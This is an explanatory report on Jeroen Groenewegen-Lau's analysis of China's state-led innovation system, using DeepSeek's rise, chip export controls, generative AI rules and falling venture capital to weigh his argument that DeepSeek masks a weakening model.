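# Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau on China's AI development, generative AI and DeepSeek

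## Groenewegen-Lau's work and the rise of DeepSeek

Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau analyses Chinese science, technology and innovation policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. He writes about how the Chinese state tries to turn research into industrial strength, and about who pays for it. In April 2025, ten weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that rivalled the best American ones at a small fraction of their price, he published a short comment titled *DeepSeek’s success masks China’s weakening innovation model*. He argued that the system that produces Chinese technology companies was declining because the state was taking over from private and foreign investors, and that DeepSeek's rise hid this decline.

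### An analyst of the innovation system

Groenewegen-Lau came to technology policy through Chinese studies. In June 2025 he testified on biotechnology before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress. According to his USCC biography, he holds a master's degree in the languages and cultures of China from Leiden University and wrote his doctoral dissertation on Chinese popular music. He spent more than ten years in China. In 2017 he set up the research portfolio on education, science and innovation at China Policy, a research and advisory company in Beijing, and he led it until December 2020. He later headed the science, technology and innovation programme at MERICS. The institute's German staff list, *Expert:innen*, still listed him as a head of programme in April 2026. By June the English list, *Experts*, gave his title as Lead Analyst and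 listed his colleagues Rebecca Arcesati and Antonia Hmaidi as co-leads of a programme.

Groenewegen-Lau describes his policy brief *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (2024) as an analysis of Beijing's vision based on "close readings of high-level policy documents and commentaries". He is therefore likely to be strong on what Beijing wants, how it organises research and where the money goes. He does not assess the engineering of AI models, and his comment on DeepSeek contains no technical discussion.

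His main subject is China's innovation system as a whole. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha's *Controlling the Innovation Chain* (February 2023) examines Beijing's attempt to align every step from basic research to the finished product. They found that the central government was taking back control of support programmes, directing them toward technologies that China would otherwise have to import, and rewarding commercial use above other research results. He has also written with Jacob Gunter on the position of foreign firms that innovate in China, with Hmaidi on the global competition for talent, and with several colleagues on state support for medical device makers.

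Quantum technology and biotechnology recur in his work. In December 2024 he and Hmaidi published a report on quantum technology, sponsored by Germany's research ministry, according to MERICS's *China and the race for quantum leadership*. In April 2025 he and Alexander Brown estimated that China's public funding for biotechnology research came to at least 20 billion yuan (2.6 billion euros) in 2023. They concluded in MERICS's *Lab leader, market ascender* that, judged by leading publications and international patents, China had overtaken Europe in most areas of the field and the United States in some, although its research ran ahead of what its own industries and hospitals could absorb. They called the public funding consistent and generous. He thus thinks highly of what the state has achieved by funding laboratories, though he is sceptical of it as an investor in companies.

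### Where AI fits

Little of this output concerns AI. *Industrial Policy and Technology*, MERICS's running list of publications in his field, includes eight items under his name from January 2025 to July 2026. Five concern biotechnology or pharmaceuticals. The others are a podcast on quantum technology, a report with Gunter on the trade-offs of innovating in China, and the DeepSeek comment. The comment, a four-minute read, was first published by the news service Science Business on 3 April 2025. The 2024 brief, his other text that bears on AI, covers the whole innovation system and mentions AI only in passing. He also wrote a September 2024 MERICS newsletter with three others, which covered Chinese language models and weight-loss drugs.

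Groenewegen-Lau had the worry behind his DeepSeek comment before DeepSeek became famous. In December 2024 he published a comment titled "Impatient for tech breakthroughs, the Communist Party is pushing aside private initiatives". DeepSeek's rise gave him a prominent case to test that view against.

Most of what MERICS publishes on AI comes from Arcesati, Hmaidi and Wendy Chang. Together they wrote its main report on the subject, *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* (2025), which covers everything from chips to language models. This division of work was already visible in 2024, when MERICS and the University of California ran a joint series of policy briefs. Groenewegen-Lau wrote the one on Beijing's programme for directing researchers and companies at technological bottlenecks. Arcesati wrote the MERICS brief on AI, which covered a state megaproject for computing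 power and the use of the same "whole-of-nation" approach to build large AI models. The MERICS staff profiles show the same division. Groenewegen-Lau's lists strategic emerging industries, research collaboration and technology transfer, while AI appears under Arcesati and Chang.

MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi* indicates that Groenewegen-Lau headed the programme in which Chang and Hmaidi worked when their report came out. He may well have influenced their work, but nobody outside the institute can tell which judgments, if any, were his. In January 2025, MERICS's *DeepSeek + US China policy under Trump + Real estate* carried a warning that state capital usually comes with conditions, such as a say in strategic decisions. The warning resembles what he wrote two months later, but the text is unsigned and cannot be attributed to him with confidence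 either.

### DeepSeek and its models

DeepSeek is an AI developer in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou. It makes large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. The company was founded in May 2023, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Deeper Than DeepSeek*. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was 40 when the company became famous, and MERICS described his team as fresh graduates.

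Unusually for a young technology company, DeepSeek rose without investment from venture capitalists, government guidance funds or state-owned enterprises. Start-ups normally raise venture capital, which is private investment in exchange for a share of ownership, from backers who hope the company will become a unicorn, a start-up worth 1 billion US dollars or more. In China they can also raise money from government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds meant to steer money, including private money, into sectors the government favours. State-owned enterprises, companies that the central or a local government owns or controls, invest in start-ups as well. Groenewegen-Lau names DeepSeek's main source of finance as a hedge fund, a private fund that trades in financial markets, which Liang had set up earlier.

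However, Brazil (2025) points out in *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, both belong to a technology corridor in Hangzhou that receives heavy state subsidies. Groenewegen-Lau accepts that DeepSeek benefited from China's innovation policies. He claims only that neither guidance funds nor government purchasing created it.

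DeepSeek released V3, the first of its two breakthrough models, at Christmas 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training that determine how it behaves, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. It came close to the best American models, and people in the American technology industry began to talk about it, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. The wider public hardly noticed the release.

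R1, a reasoning model, followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained V3 further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, so that it wrote out a chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, had introduced this type of model a few months earlier with o1. R1 matched o1 on many tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming, and beat it on some. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim put the price of using R1 at 4 per cent of o1's, but added that DeepSeek's profit margins might be thin and that Google had yet to publish prices for its own reasoning models.

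Unlike OpenAI's o1, R1 was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download, run and adapt its trained parameters. Companies could install it on their own machines instead of sending their questions to OpenAI, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon soon offered it through their cloud services.

### Chips, cost and the market

R1 caused alarm in the United States partly because American policy was meant to make such a model hard to build in China. Since October 2022, US export controls had restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip that stayed within the limits. MERICS described the H800 as less advanced than Nvidia's best chips and reported DeepSeek's statement that it had used only about 2,000 of them. Lin and Heim wrote that the H800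 matched the H100's performance. Both descriptions are partly true, since the H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly.

The two accounts also disagree about which model DeepSeek trained on the chips. MERICS says R1, while Lin and Heim say V3. Since R1 is V3 with further training, most of the work went into V3 either way. The US government closed the gap in October 2023 by banning sales of the H800 as well. DeepSeek denies having trained its models on illegally imported chips. Brazil cites data suggesting that Chinese firms may have obtained banned chips through Singapore, which Singapore disputes.

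DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at 5.6 million dollars. That covers only the training of one model, and developing it cost much more. The figure excludes earlier experiments, which Lin and Heim compare to the many failed mixtures a chemistry laboratory uses up before it settles on a formula. It also excludes a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the first of its kind in Asia, which DeepSeek acquired before the export controls began. Lin and Heim suggest that the company's gains in efficiency may be due in large part to that early access. Liang has named the embargo on high-end chips as DeepSeek's main constraint, which makes it unlikely that the company had found a way to do without them.

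DeepSeek's engineers were very good, but some of the saving was to be expected. According to Lin and Heim, better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months for twelve years. They place V3 at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months before. On the same trend, a model of that quality should have needed about a sixth of the computing power by the end of 2024, whoever built it.

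Investors reacted to the headline figure on Monday 27 January 2025, when the Nasdaq, the American stock exchange where many technology companies trade, fell by 3 per cent. Nvidia's shares lost nearly 17 per cent, which took 589 billion dollars off its market value, the largest one-day loss of any company in history. Investors reasoned that if a little-known Chinese firm could match OpenAI with 2,000 second-tier chips, the world might need far fewer of Nvidia's best. Lin and Heim thought this was a mistake, because American companies with hundreds of thousands of chips could adopt the same methods and train still stronger models. At MERICS it was Arcesati who commented at the time, telling the institute's newsletter that DeepSeek did not show the export controls had failed, since they take a while to work and Chinese companies had been able to stockpile chips before October 2023.

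DeepSeek's next flagship, V4, did not appear until 24 April 2026, and it caused much less excitement. In the company's own tests, the strongest version fell just short of the models that leading American competitors had released three to six months earlier. After an introductory offer ended in May, it was to cost customers between a tenth and a quarter as much as American equivalents, but The Economist (2026) judged that, unlike its predecessor, it had not been particularly cheap to build. In June DeepSeek closed its first round of outside funding, worth more than 7 billion dollars. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that Liang put in a controlling share himself and that the largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. A second round raised 105.5 billion yuan (15.8 billion dollars) from nearly 30 investors,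 according to foreign media reports that TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* relayed on 30 October. It was the largest venture investment in a Chinese AI company so far and valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan, or about 92 billion dollars. Technology companies supplied 41.9 per cent of the new money, the Chinese state 27 per cent (some 28 billion yuan) and venture capital firms 26.5 per cent.

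## How the Chinese state directs and regulates AI

The Chinese state became a large investor in DeepSeek only after the company was famous. In his February 2024 brief, *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, Groenewegen-Lau had examined how far the state can bring about technological breakthroughs itself. He concluded that it does best where China can copy an established technology, such as navigation satellites or high-speed rail. China's successes in solar panels, electric vehicles and digital platforms owed much more to private entrepreneurs, and he expected AI to depend on companies' initiative too. He thought the state's programme was unlikely to spur technology entrepreneurs to innovate.

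### The whole-of-nation system

Beijing calls its programme for tackling technological bottlenecks the "new-style whole-of-nation system". The term became prominent in 2019, and the system has a central place in the Five-Year Plan for 2021–25. It is modelled on the Mao-era effort that gave China nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles within a few years, even though the break with the Soviet Union had cut China off from its main source of know-how. A single body, the Central Special Commission, oversaw that work. In March 2023 Xi Jinping set up a similar body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, and turned the science ministry into its supporting agency.

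Beijing's task differs from Mao's because private companies, which answer to customers and shareholders, now have much of the expertise it needs. From the late 1970s, China also loosened political control of science and left more decisions about resources to markets and local governments. According to Groenewegen-Lau, Beijing tries to enlist private firms through incentives, regulation and political steering. It wants them to take entrepreneurial risks on problems that officials consider important.

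Groenewegen-Lau compares the system to China's Olympic programme. Sports officials do not know in advance who will win gold, so they pay for training, hold local contests, promote the winners from tier to tier and leave the daily work to trusted partners. International competition then shows who is good. Industry has no medal table, so the state judges firms by the volume and value of their exports and gives more support to those that succeed abroad. At home, Beijing lets foreign firms such as Apple and Tesla sell under controlled conditions and watches how much of the market their Chinese rivals win. It relies on these outside measures because it does not trust local data on how competitive Chinese companies are.

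However, exports are a poor measure of how well open-weight AI models do. DeepSeek gave R1 away, so the model's influence abroad hardly appears in trade figures. Download counts and international rankings would be closer to a medal table.

### The missing shortlist

Groenewegen-Lau found nothing in public information to show what the Chinese state has chosen to concentrate the nation's resources on. The state had made such choices before, in the 16 science and technology megaprojects it ran between 2006 and 2020. These included the projects behind the BeiDou navigation satellites, Huawei's 5G networks and the C919 airliner, each supervised by one organisation. The government announced 15 more megaprojects in its plan for 2016–20 and added AI in 2017. The details should have appeared in a long-term plan for 2021–35, but the government never published it.

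The scholars Barry Naughton, Siwen Xiao and Yaosheng Xu identified about 50 priority technologies from the available documents. Groenewegen-Lau thought this was too many technologies, in fields too broad, to count as a concentrated effort. He also found no clear priorities in data on research funding, investment, publications and patents, and no list of organisations in charge of particular technologies.

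This is mainly evidence about what Beijing discloses. The unpublished plan may well contain a shortlist, and Groenewegen-Lau concedes that outsiders can now hardly tell which lobbies win state support. Funding and patent data are stronger evidence because a large shift of resources is harder to hide than a document, though they would also miss secret projects.

The Chinese government has selected leading firms for an AI "national team" since 2017 and asked them to build up particular areas of AI, according to Arcesati in MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* (2024). In July 2023 six companies, Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, China Mobile, iFlytek and Alibaba, were assigned to develop national standards for large language models under the Shanghai AI Lab. But resources were not concentrated in the selected companies. Chinese companies and laboratories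 had already produced 79 large models by May 2023. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and delegate to China's political advisory conference, complained that this "battle of a hundred models" had scattered the country's computing power, and he wanted the state to form teams as it had to develop nuclear weapons.

The chosen companies did not build the best Chinese model either. MERICS's main report on AI, by Chang and colleagues, lists scores for March 2025 from SuperCLUE, a benchmark of tasks in Chinese. DeepSeek, which the government had not picked, scored 70.3 with R1. Alibaba came fairly close with 66.4, but Qihoo 360 reached only 59.1, Baidu 47.6 and iFlytek 40.8. The government had picked these four firms to write standards, so the scores do not prove that it chose badly.

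Chang and colleagues also found that state support varies by layer of the technology, from chips at the bottom, to machine learning frameworks (the software toolkits developers use to build and train models), to models and their applications at the top. The state gives by far the most to chips, including a national fund whose third phase alone came to 340 billion yuan. It entrusts the frameworks to large technology companies, chiefly Baidu and Huawei. Model developers benefit from a favourable environment but receive much less direct support. Groenewegen-Lau's finding therefore holds for models but not for chips, where US export controls have made the priority obvious.

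Beijing has since widened its AI policy. The government's annual work reports for 2024 and 2025 included an "AI Plus" initiative to promote AI in manufacturing, electric vehicles, robotics, education and medicine, and it became a national strategy in August 2025. A MERICS headline that October described its aim as "integration across sectors".

AI Plus does fit another of Groenewegen-Lau's observations in the 2024 brief, that Chinese policy writings consistently called for three things in the same order: consolidating China's leads, upgrading traditional industry, and accelerating innovation through the whole-of-nation system. AI Plus treats AI largely as a tool for upgrading traditional industry.

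The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026–30, does not resolve the tension between state and market. According to *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026), the plan's October 2025 text names the combination of efficient markets and a proactive government as a fundamental principle. Groenewegen-Lau had quoted nearly the same formula in 2024 to summarize the problem.

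### Between the laboratory and the market

His second main finding concerns the gap between academic research and industry, known in Chinese policy as the two-layers problem. Groenewegen-Lau describes invention as going from zero to one and scaling up as going from one to 100. China does well close to zero, where its researchers produce a growing share of the world's most cited papers, and close to 100, where its manufacturers make proven products quickly and cheaply. It is weak around one, where somebody has to turn an invention into a product and slowly bring it to scale.

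His evidence is that growth in papers and patents has not brought matching growth in total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. In addition, most of China's commercial successes, from search engines and ride hailing to batteries and drones, built on ideas from abroad. The productivity figures are only indirect evidence, because productivity depends on much besides research. He attributes the problem to Chinese firms, which tend to regard risky basic research as the state's job, and to research institutions, where many people see no urgency in closing the gap.

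Groenewegen-Lau does not apply the scale to AI, but an invented example can show how it would work. Suppose a university laboratory finds a way to make a language model summarise patient records with fewer errors, and publishes the method. The work is close to zero on the scale. It reaches one when a company turns the method into a program that a few hospitals use every day. To do that, the company needs records to test the program on, doctors to check the results and enough money to survive two years without sales. The work reaches 100 when a large cloud company installs the program in thousands of hospitals and cuts the price. The laboratory has little reason to develop the program, since its staff advance by publishing papers, and the cloud company prefers to wait for a proven product. The method may therefore go unused until a foreign start-up makes it work, after which Chinese companies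 catch up fast.

Beijing has several remedies for this. In a procedure called "unveiling the list", an agency publishes a technical problem and research teams compete to solve it. Schindowski and colleagues distinguish two versions. In one, the agency selects a single team, so the project may fail if that team does. In the other, called "horse racing", several teams work on the same task and the agency picks one or two winners at the end. Local governments also form consortia of companies and universities and support a new type of research institute meant to serve the market.

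Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen is one such institute, and states on its website that it implements the whole-of-nation system. According to the MERICS brief on AI, the lab and Huawei lead the development of a network of computing centres meant to let users draw computing power much as they draw electricity, and the lab's infrastructure helped Huawei develop the PanGu language models. Groenewegen-Lau judged the remedies as a whole piecemeal and slow, because the state was centralising control at the same time.

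The gap has proved narrower in language models than his scale suggests. According to Chang and colleagues, Zhipu AI, a well-known developer, is a spin-off of Tsinghua University, and the start-up Wenge came out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. DeepSeek did its own research, published it and sold the result. A trained model is both a research result and a product, so a company can go all the way from zero to one by itself. DeepSeek partly supports his remark about foreign ideas. Chang and colleagues attribute its breakthrough to a combination of existing techniques, and other Chinese developers used the architecture of Llama, a model the American company Meta had released for anyone to use.

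The frameworks show the weakness around "one" more clearly. Huawei opened its framework MindSpore to all developers in 2020. In April 2025 Chang and colleagues searched for it on Gitee, a Chinese site where programmers share code, and got 684 results, against more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow, which American companies developed. Huawei has a working product that few people use. The two-layers problem cannot explain this, because the research did not have to pass from a university to a company. Developers have little reason to leave tools that the rest of the world uses.

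China has trouble making enough advanced AI chips. Several Chinese companies can design competitive ones, but they all depend on limited capacity at SMIC, the only Chinese manufacturer able to make advanced chips. Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips in 2024, while Nvidia sold more than a million H20 chips in China. China is normally strong at mass production, but American, Japanese and Dutch export controls keep out the best chipmaking machines.

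### Local governments and the platform view

AI companies often deal with a city or a province rather than with Beijing. Some local governments are investors. In a December 2024 comment, Groenewegen-Lau noted that officials in the city of Hefei have to act like venture capitalists, a model Xi had endorsed that October. Other local governments subsidise computing power with vouchers, which Chang and colleagues found typically cover 20 to 50 per cent of a developer's computing costs. Shenzhen, the most generous city, offers up to 10 million yuan per company a year and up to 500 million yuan in total.

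Local governments can also create demand. Beijing's city government promotes practical uses of AI and opens selected public data for training models. But local governments have a mixed record as buyers of new technology. In 2009 the central government had ten cities electrify their buses and taxis, and Schindowski and colleagues report that none reached its target.

This activity is wasteful. By March 2023, more than 30 cities were building or planning computing centres for AI. Two years later, Chang and colleagues reported that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were unused, and blamed hype among companies and local governments.

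According to a rival view of Chinese policy, the state works like a platform, providing computing power, data, laboratories and early customers to competing companies. The waste can then be acceptable, because officials do not have to know which companies will win as long as many can afford to try. Arcesati comes close to this view in the MERICS brief when she compares the government to an "ecosystem orchestrator". Naughton gives the state a more forceful role in IGCC's *Re-engineering the Innovation Chain* (2024), calling it a "compulsory matchmaker" between organisations and firms.

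Wei Chen and Shiping Tang take nearly the opposite view. In *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't*, published in The East is Read, they argue that industrial policy succeeds when one powerful agency coordinates it. The Ministry of Railways could centralise purchasing, bargain with foreign suppliers and set technical standards, and China got a competitive high-speed railway. Chinese makers of conventional cars had state support without such coordination and struggled for decades.

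For language models, the platform view fits the evidence better. DeepSeek and Alibaba emerged from a crowded field that no agency coordinated. But DeepSeek had bought its own chips and relied little on public computing centres, so its success is weak evidence that the state's platform works.

Much of this view is already in Groenewegen-Lau's Olympic comparison, since sports officials also run contests instead of choosing the winners in advance. But he has doubts about the organisers, and in the 2024 brief he pointed out that Beijing was entrusting innovation and start-ups to its most conservative institutions: military organisations, old state laboratories, state-owned enterprises and public financial institutions. He was more worried by December 2024, when party organisations in half of China's provinces had set up branches of the new science commission. He wrote that the party's impatience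 was undermining the roles of both the private sector and the state.

### Whether his view has moved

The April 2026 paper with Robin Schindowski, an economist at KU Leuven, and Max Zenglein of the Conference Board, a business research group, departs from the 2024 brief on one important point by describing a sector, chips, in which Beijing does concentrate resources. According to Schindowski and colleagues, the government changed its approach after corruption scandals at the national chip fund and the US export controls of 2022. It now relies on a few national champions, above all Huawei, to pool resources on a narrow set of critical links in the supply chain. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and the state planning agency identify the bottlenecks and allocate resources. Huawei brings in suppliers, manufacturers and public research institutes to work on the bottlenecks. The most critical is extreme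 ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips and which export controls keep from China.

For chips, the new paper names both the priorities and the company in charge, neither of which Groenewegen-Lau had found in 2024. The change is smaller than it looks, because he had already written in the brief that lithography, as a foreign technology China could emulate, might suit the whole-of-nation method. The evidence is also thin, since the three authors call the information on the period since 2022 limited and base part of their list of companies in the lithography project on another analyst's educated guess.

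His position on the two-layers problem is the same. The paper adds that basic research made up only 6 to 7 per cent of China's research spending in 2024, while shares above 20 per cent are common in developed countries.

His account of local governments has become more critical of the central government. In 2024 he presented the whole-of-nation system as part of a trend to restrict local officials' freedom, a freedom that had sometimes led to protectionism. Schindowski and colleagues find that, under tighter control, local governments now follow Beijing's priorities even where these do not suit the local economy. Many regions therefore build up the same industries, which can lead to overcapacity and price wars.

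The paper is more neutral in tone than the brief, but it does not withdraw his doubts about entrepreneurs. It describes how Chinese industrial policy is designed and explicitly does not measure whether the policies work. It has no case study of AI, and he is one of three authors, so it reveals little about how he would now judge the state's role in language models.

### The rules for generative AI

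The Chinese state funds AI and also controls which services reach the public. Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations* records that on 13 July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and several ministries issued rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. These Interim Measures were China's first regulation specifically for such services, according to White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China*. Groenewegen-Lau does not discuss them in the 2024 brief.

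The draft had required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard the Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought a chatbot might be unable to meet. The regulator then relaxed some of its plans, which MERICS suggests it did to support Chinese developers in the competition with the United States.

Services must file if they have what MLex, a regulatory news service, calls "public opinion or social mobilization attributes". The obvious example is a chatbot open to everyone. Developers must assess the security of their own product and submit information about how they trained it to a government registry. They must also show how the product avoids 31 categories of risk, which *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* lists as ranging from discrimination and psychological harm to "violating core socialist values". The local office of the CAC forwards the filing to the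 central office, which must give its approval before the product appears in the public registry.

ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two specialists' views on whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who have observed that many firms now only register their security assessments with local offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found that regulators in practice began to treat registration more like licensing. Sheehan's description is more accurate if the central office can withhold approval, although firms whose filings pass as a formality may notice little difference.

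Beijing has continued to add rules. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and commits the government to stronger monitoring of AI risks and oversight of AI safety, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. On 3 April the CAC published draft rules for digital avatars that would require providers to protect personal information, and invited comments until 6 May.

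## His argument that DeepSeek hides a weakening system

In his April 2025 comment, Groenewegen-Lau treated DeepSeek as an exception that had raised morale in a troubled industry but could not fix the system behind it. He predicted that the number of tech unicorns would keep falling as long as the state, rather than the market, decided which companies developed which technologies. His description of 2024 was broadly right, but his prediction proved wrong within about a year.

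### The fall in venture capital

Venture capital in China had been declining since 2021. Groenewegen-Lau cites figures from Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding, showing that it fell another 32 per cent in 2024, to 33 billion dollars. American companies received 178 billion that year and European ones 51 billion. China's market was one and a half times the size of Europe's in 2020 but two thirds as large by 2024.

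The 33 billion covers all investment in start-ups based in China, according to CryptoRank's *China Leads Asia’s Venture Downturn*, a reprint of a Crunchbase article, though he calls it "inbound" venture capital, which suggests foreign money. It includes more than a billion dollars for the model developer Moonshot AI, in a round led by Alibaba and HongShan, formerly the Chinese arm of the American investor Sequoia, and 2.6 billion for Zhiji and Avatr, two electric car brands backed by state-owned carmakers. The total therefore doesn't show how much foreign investors withdrew or how much the state put in. Private investment was smaller than the total, which fits his argument.

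A second database confirms the amount but not the speed of the fall. Crowdfund Insider's *China VC Funding Down by 22.5% YoY* reports that the data company GlobalData counted 32.3 billion dollars in the first eleven months of 2024, 22.5 per cent less than a year earlier.

The cause is harder to establish. Crunchbase blamed China's falling prices and wages, along with geopolitical tension. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, also stress weak demand, overcapacity and deflation, although they trace these partly to how Beijing governs the economy. Groenewegen-Lau mentions weak growth but bases his argument on the state's role. A weak economy would have deterred investors even if the state had bought no shares in start-ups.

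Part of the decline was worldwide. More than 600 companies became unicorns in 2021 and only 100 in 2023, according to CryptoRank's *Rise Of AI Drives US Growth In New Unicorns*, another Crunchbase reprint. But the United States recovered in 2024 while China fell further, so China had a problem of its own.

### Fewer unicorns

Groenewegen-Lau divides China's technology companies into generations. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent appeared around the turn of the millennium, and the ride-hailing firm Didi, the fashion platform Shein and TikTok's owner ByteDance followed about a decade later. In the 2020s new giants became rarer. By 2024, he writes, China was producing about two unicorns a month, twice Europe's rate but only 40 per cent of America's. Xi Jinping asked that year why there were fewer new unicorns, and Chinese internet users replied, "because of you, Chairman".

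Crunchbase's count is worse for China than his. It lists 17 new Chinese unicorns and 65 new American ones in 2024, so China added 1.4 a month, 26 per cent of the American rate. China had added 29 the year before. Britain, France and Germany together added nine in 2024, so his comparison with Europe is about right.

The Hurun Research Institute in Shanghai, which ranks wealth and companies, finds many more Chinese unicorns than Crunchbase does. It counted 56 new ones in 2023, as the South China Morning Post's *China added 1 unicorn per week last year despite slumping global investments* reported, and roughly 36 the year after. Both counts fell. The totals differ even more. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, gives 158 Chinese unicorns for 2025, while Hurun had 343. For the United States the two figures are close, at 718 and 758, so comparisons of China with other countries depend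 heavily on which count is used.

Unicorns are also an odd measure of the strength of Chinese AI, because the status depends on a private company's estimated price, and a company with no outside investors has no obvious price. DeepSeek was the best-known AI company in China when Groenewegen-Lau wrote about it in April 2025, but it did not enter Hurun's unicorn list until 2026.

### Why foreign investors left

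Foreign venture capitalists gave the first generation of Chinese internet companies money and advice on how to grow. They made their return by selling their shares once a company listed on an American stock exchange. According to Groenewegen-Lau, the Chinese and American governments then closed this route. From around 2020, Beijing insisted that strategic technology companies be Chinese-owned, which effectively scuttled Didi's American listing in 2021. In 2025, Washington banned American venture capitalists from investing in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum computing.

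Didi is an imperfect example of an ownership rule because it did list in New York, in June 2021. Days later, Chinese regulators opened a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove its app, and Didi left the exchange the following year. The regulators' official concern was data, not foreign shareholders, but the reason made little difference to investors who were counting on a New York listing.

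Manus is better evidence for his point. Its Chinese founders started the company to develop AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, and later moved it to Singapore. The American company Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and in 2026 Beijing acted against the purchase. Investors who back Chinese founders now have to consider that Beijing may object to a sale as well as a listing, even after the company has left China.

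"Banned" is too strong a word for the American restrictions on AI investment. The Treasury's rule on outbound investment, in force since 2 January 2025, prohibits investment in AI systems meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. It also prohibits investment in developers of any system trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Investors only have to notify the Treasury if the model was trained with between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Publicly traded shares are largely exempt. The rule comes much closer to a full ban for quantum computers and advanced chips.

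DeepSeek's V3 shows where the line falls. A common estimate of training effort multiplies six operations by the number of parameters in use and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

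That is a third of the limit, so an American fund could have backed such a model after notifying the Treasury, as long as it was not meant for a prohibited use. But developers want each model to be larger than the last, and a fund that expected the next one to need three times the computing power had good reason not to invest.

Most of the American withdrawal came before the rule took effect. S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) reports that funding rounds that included American venture capital fell from $8.26 billion in 2022 to $3.93 billion in 2023, the lowest since 2013. Investors knew by then that restrictions were coming, so US policy may still have caused part of the fall.

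Crunchbase's figures imply that Chinese start-ups raised about 15.6 billion dollars less in 2024 than in 2023. Even if every round with American money had vanished, that would account for only a quarter of the drop. The two databases do not match exactly, and Americans were not the only foreign investors, but Chinese investors must have cut back heavily too. Neither Didi's fate nor the Treasury's rule directly explains that.

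### The state as investor

Beijing wanted its banks, sovereign wealth funds and state-owned enterprises to fill the gap, and told them to "invest early, small, long-term and in hard sciences". Groenewegen-Lau reports that enterprises under the central government put 40 per cent of their investment into emerging technologies in 2024, five percentage points more than in 2023. In 2025 Beijing pledged one trillion yuan (127 billion euros) for a fund for emerging and future industries. Officials argue that such money attracts many times more from private investors. He expects instead that guidance funds will follow political considerations, that many projects will fail to advance innovation and that private companies will still struggle to get loans.

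Both figures overstate how much state money start-ups could expect. A state-owned enterprise's investment in emerging technologies can include its own laboratories and factories. The trillion yuan was the fund's target size, which Beijing hoped to reach over 20 years with help from local governments and private investors.

He gives no example of a politically motivated investment, but DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, has since provided a case to examine. Before the round, some speculated that the national chip fund would lead it. Instead, Liang Wenfeng put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The state took part through a separate national fund for the AI industry, which committed 1 billion yuan.

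The state fund was the only outside investor that could buy shares in DeepSeek directly and vote them, 杨 (2026) reported in *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元*, citing foreign media. The others had to buy into a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year ban on selling. Cailian Press's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026) put the state fund's stake at about 0.28 per cent, far too little to decide a vote. Beijing has stronger means of influencing an AI company, including the power to approve its products.

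State investors supplied 27 per cent of the money in the second round, in October, compared with about 2 per cent from the AI fund in the first. Groenewegen-Lau had warned of a move in this direction. But the state was following the market, since DeepSeek was by then the country's most sought-after AI start-up and any investor might have wanted a share. The investment was also sizeable, and was not an early one. It suggests that officials find it easier to back a company that has already succeeded than to take the risks Beijing asks of them, but it does not show them steering technology.

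### The six little dragons

DeepSeek is one of the start-ups that Chinese media call the "six little dragons of Hangzhou". The others are the video game studio Game Science, the robot makers Unitree and DeepRobotics, the brain-computer interface company BrainCo, and the design software company ManyCore. Groenewegen-Lau argues that innovation policy helped all six, but that state purchasing and guidance funds did not create them. On his account, the successes that revived optimism about the Chinese system did not come from its state-led part.

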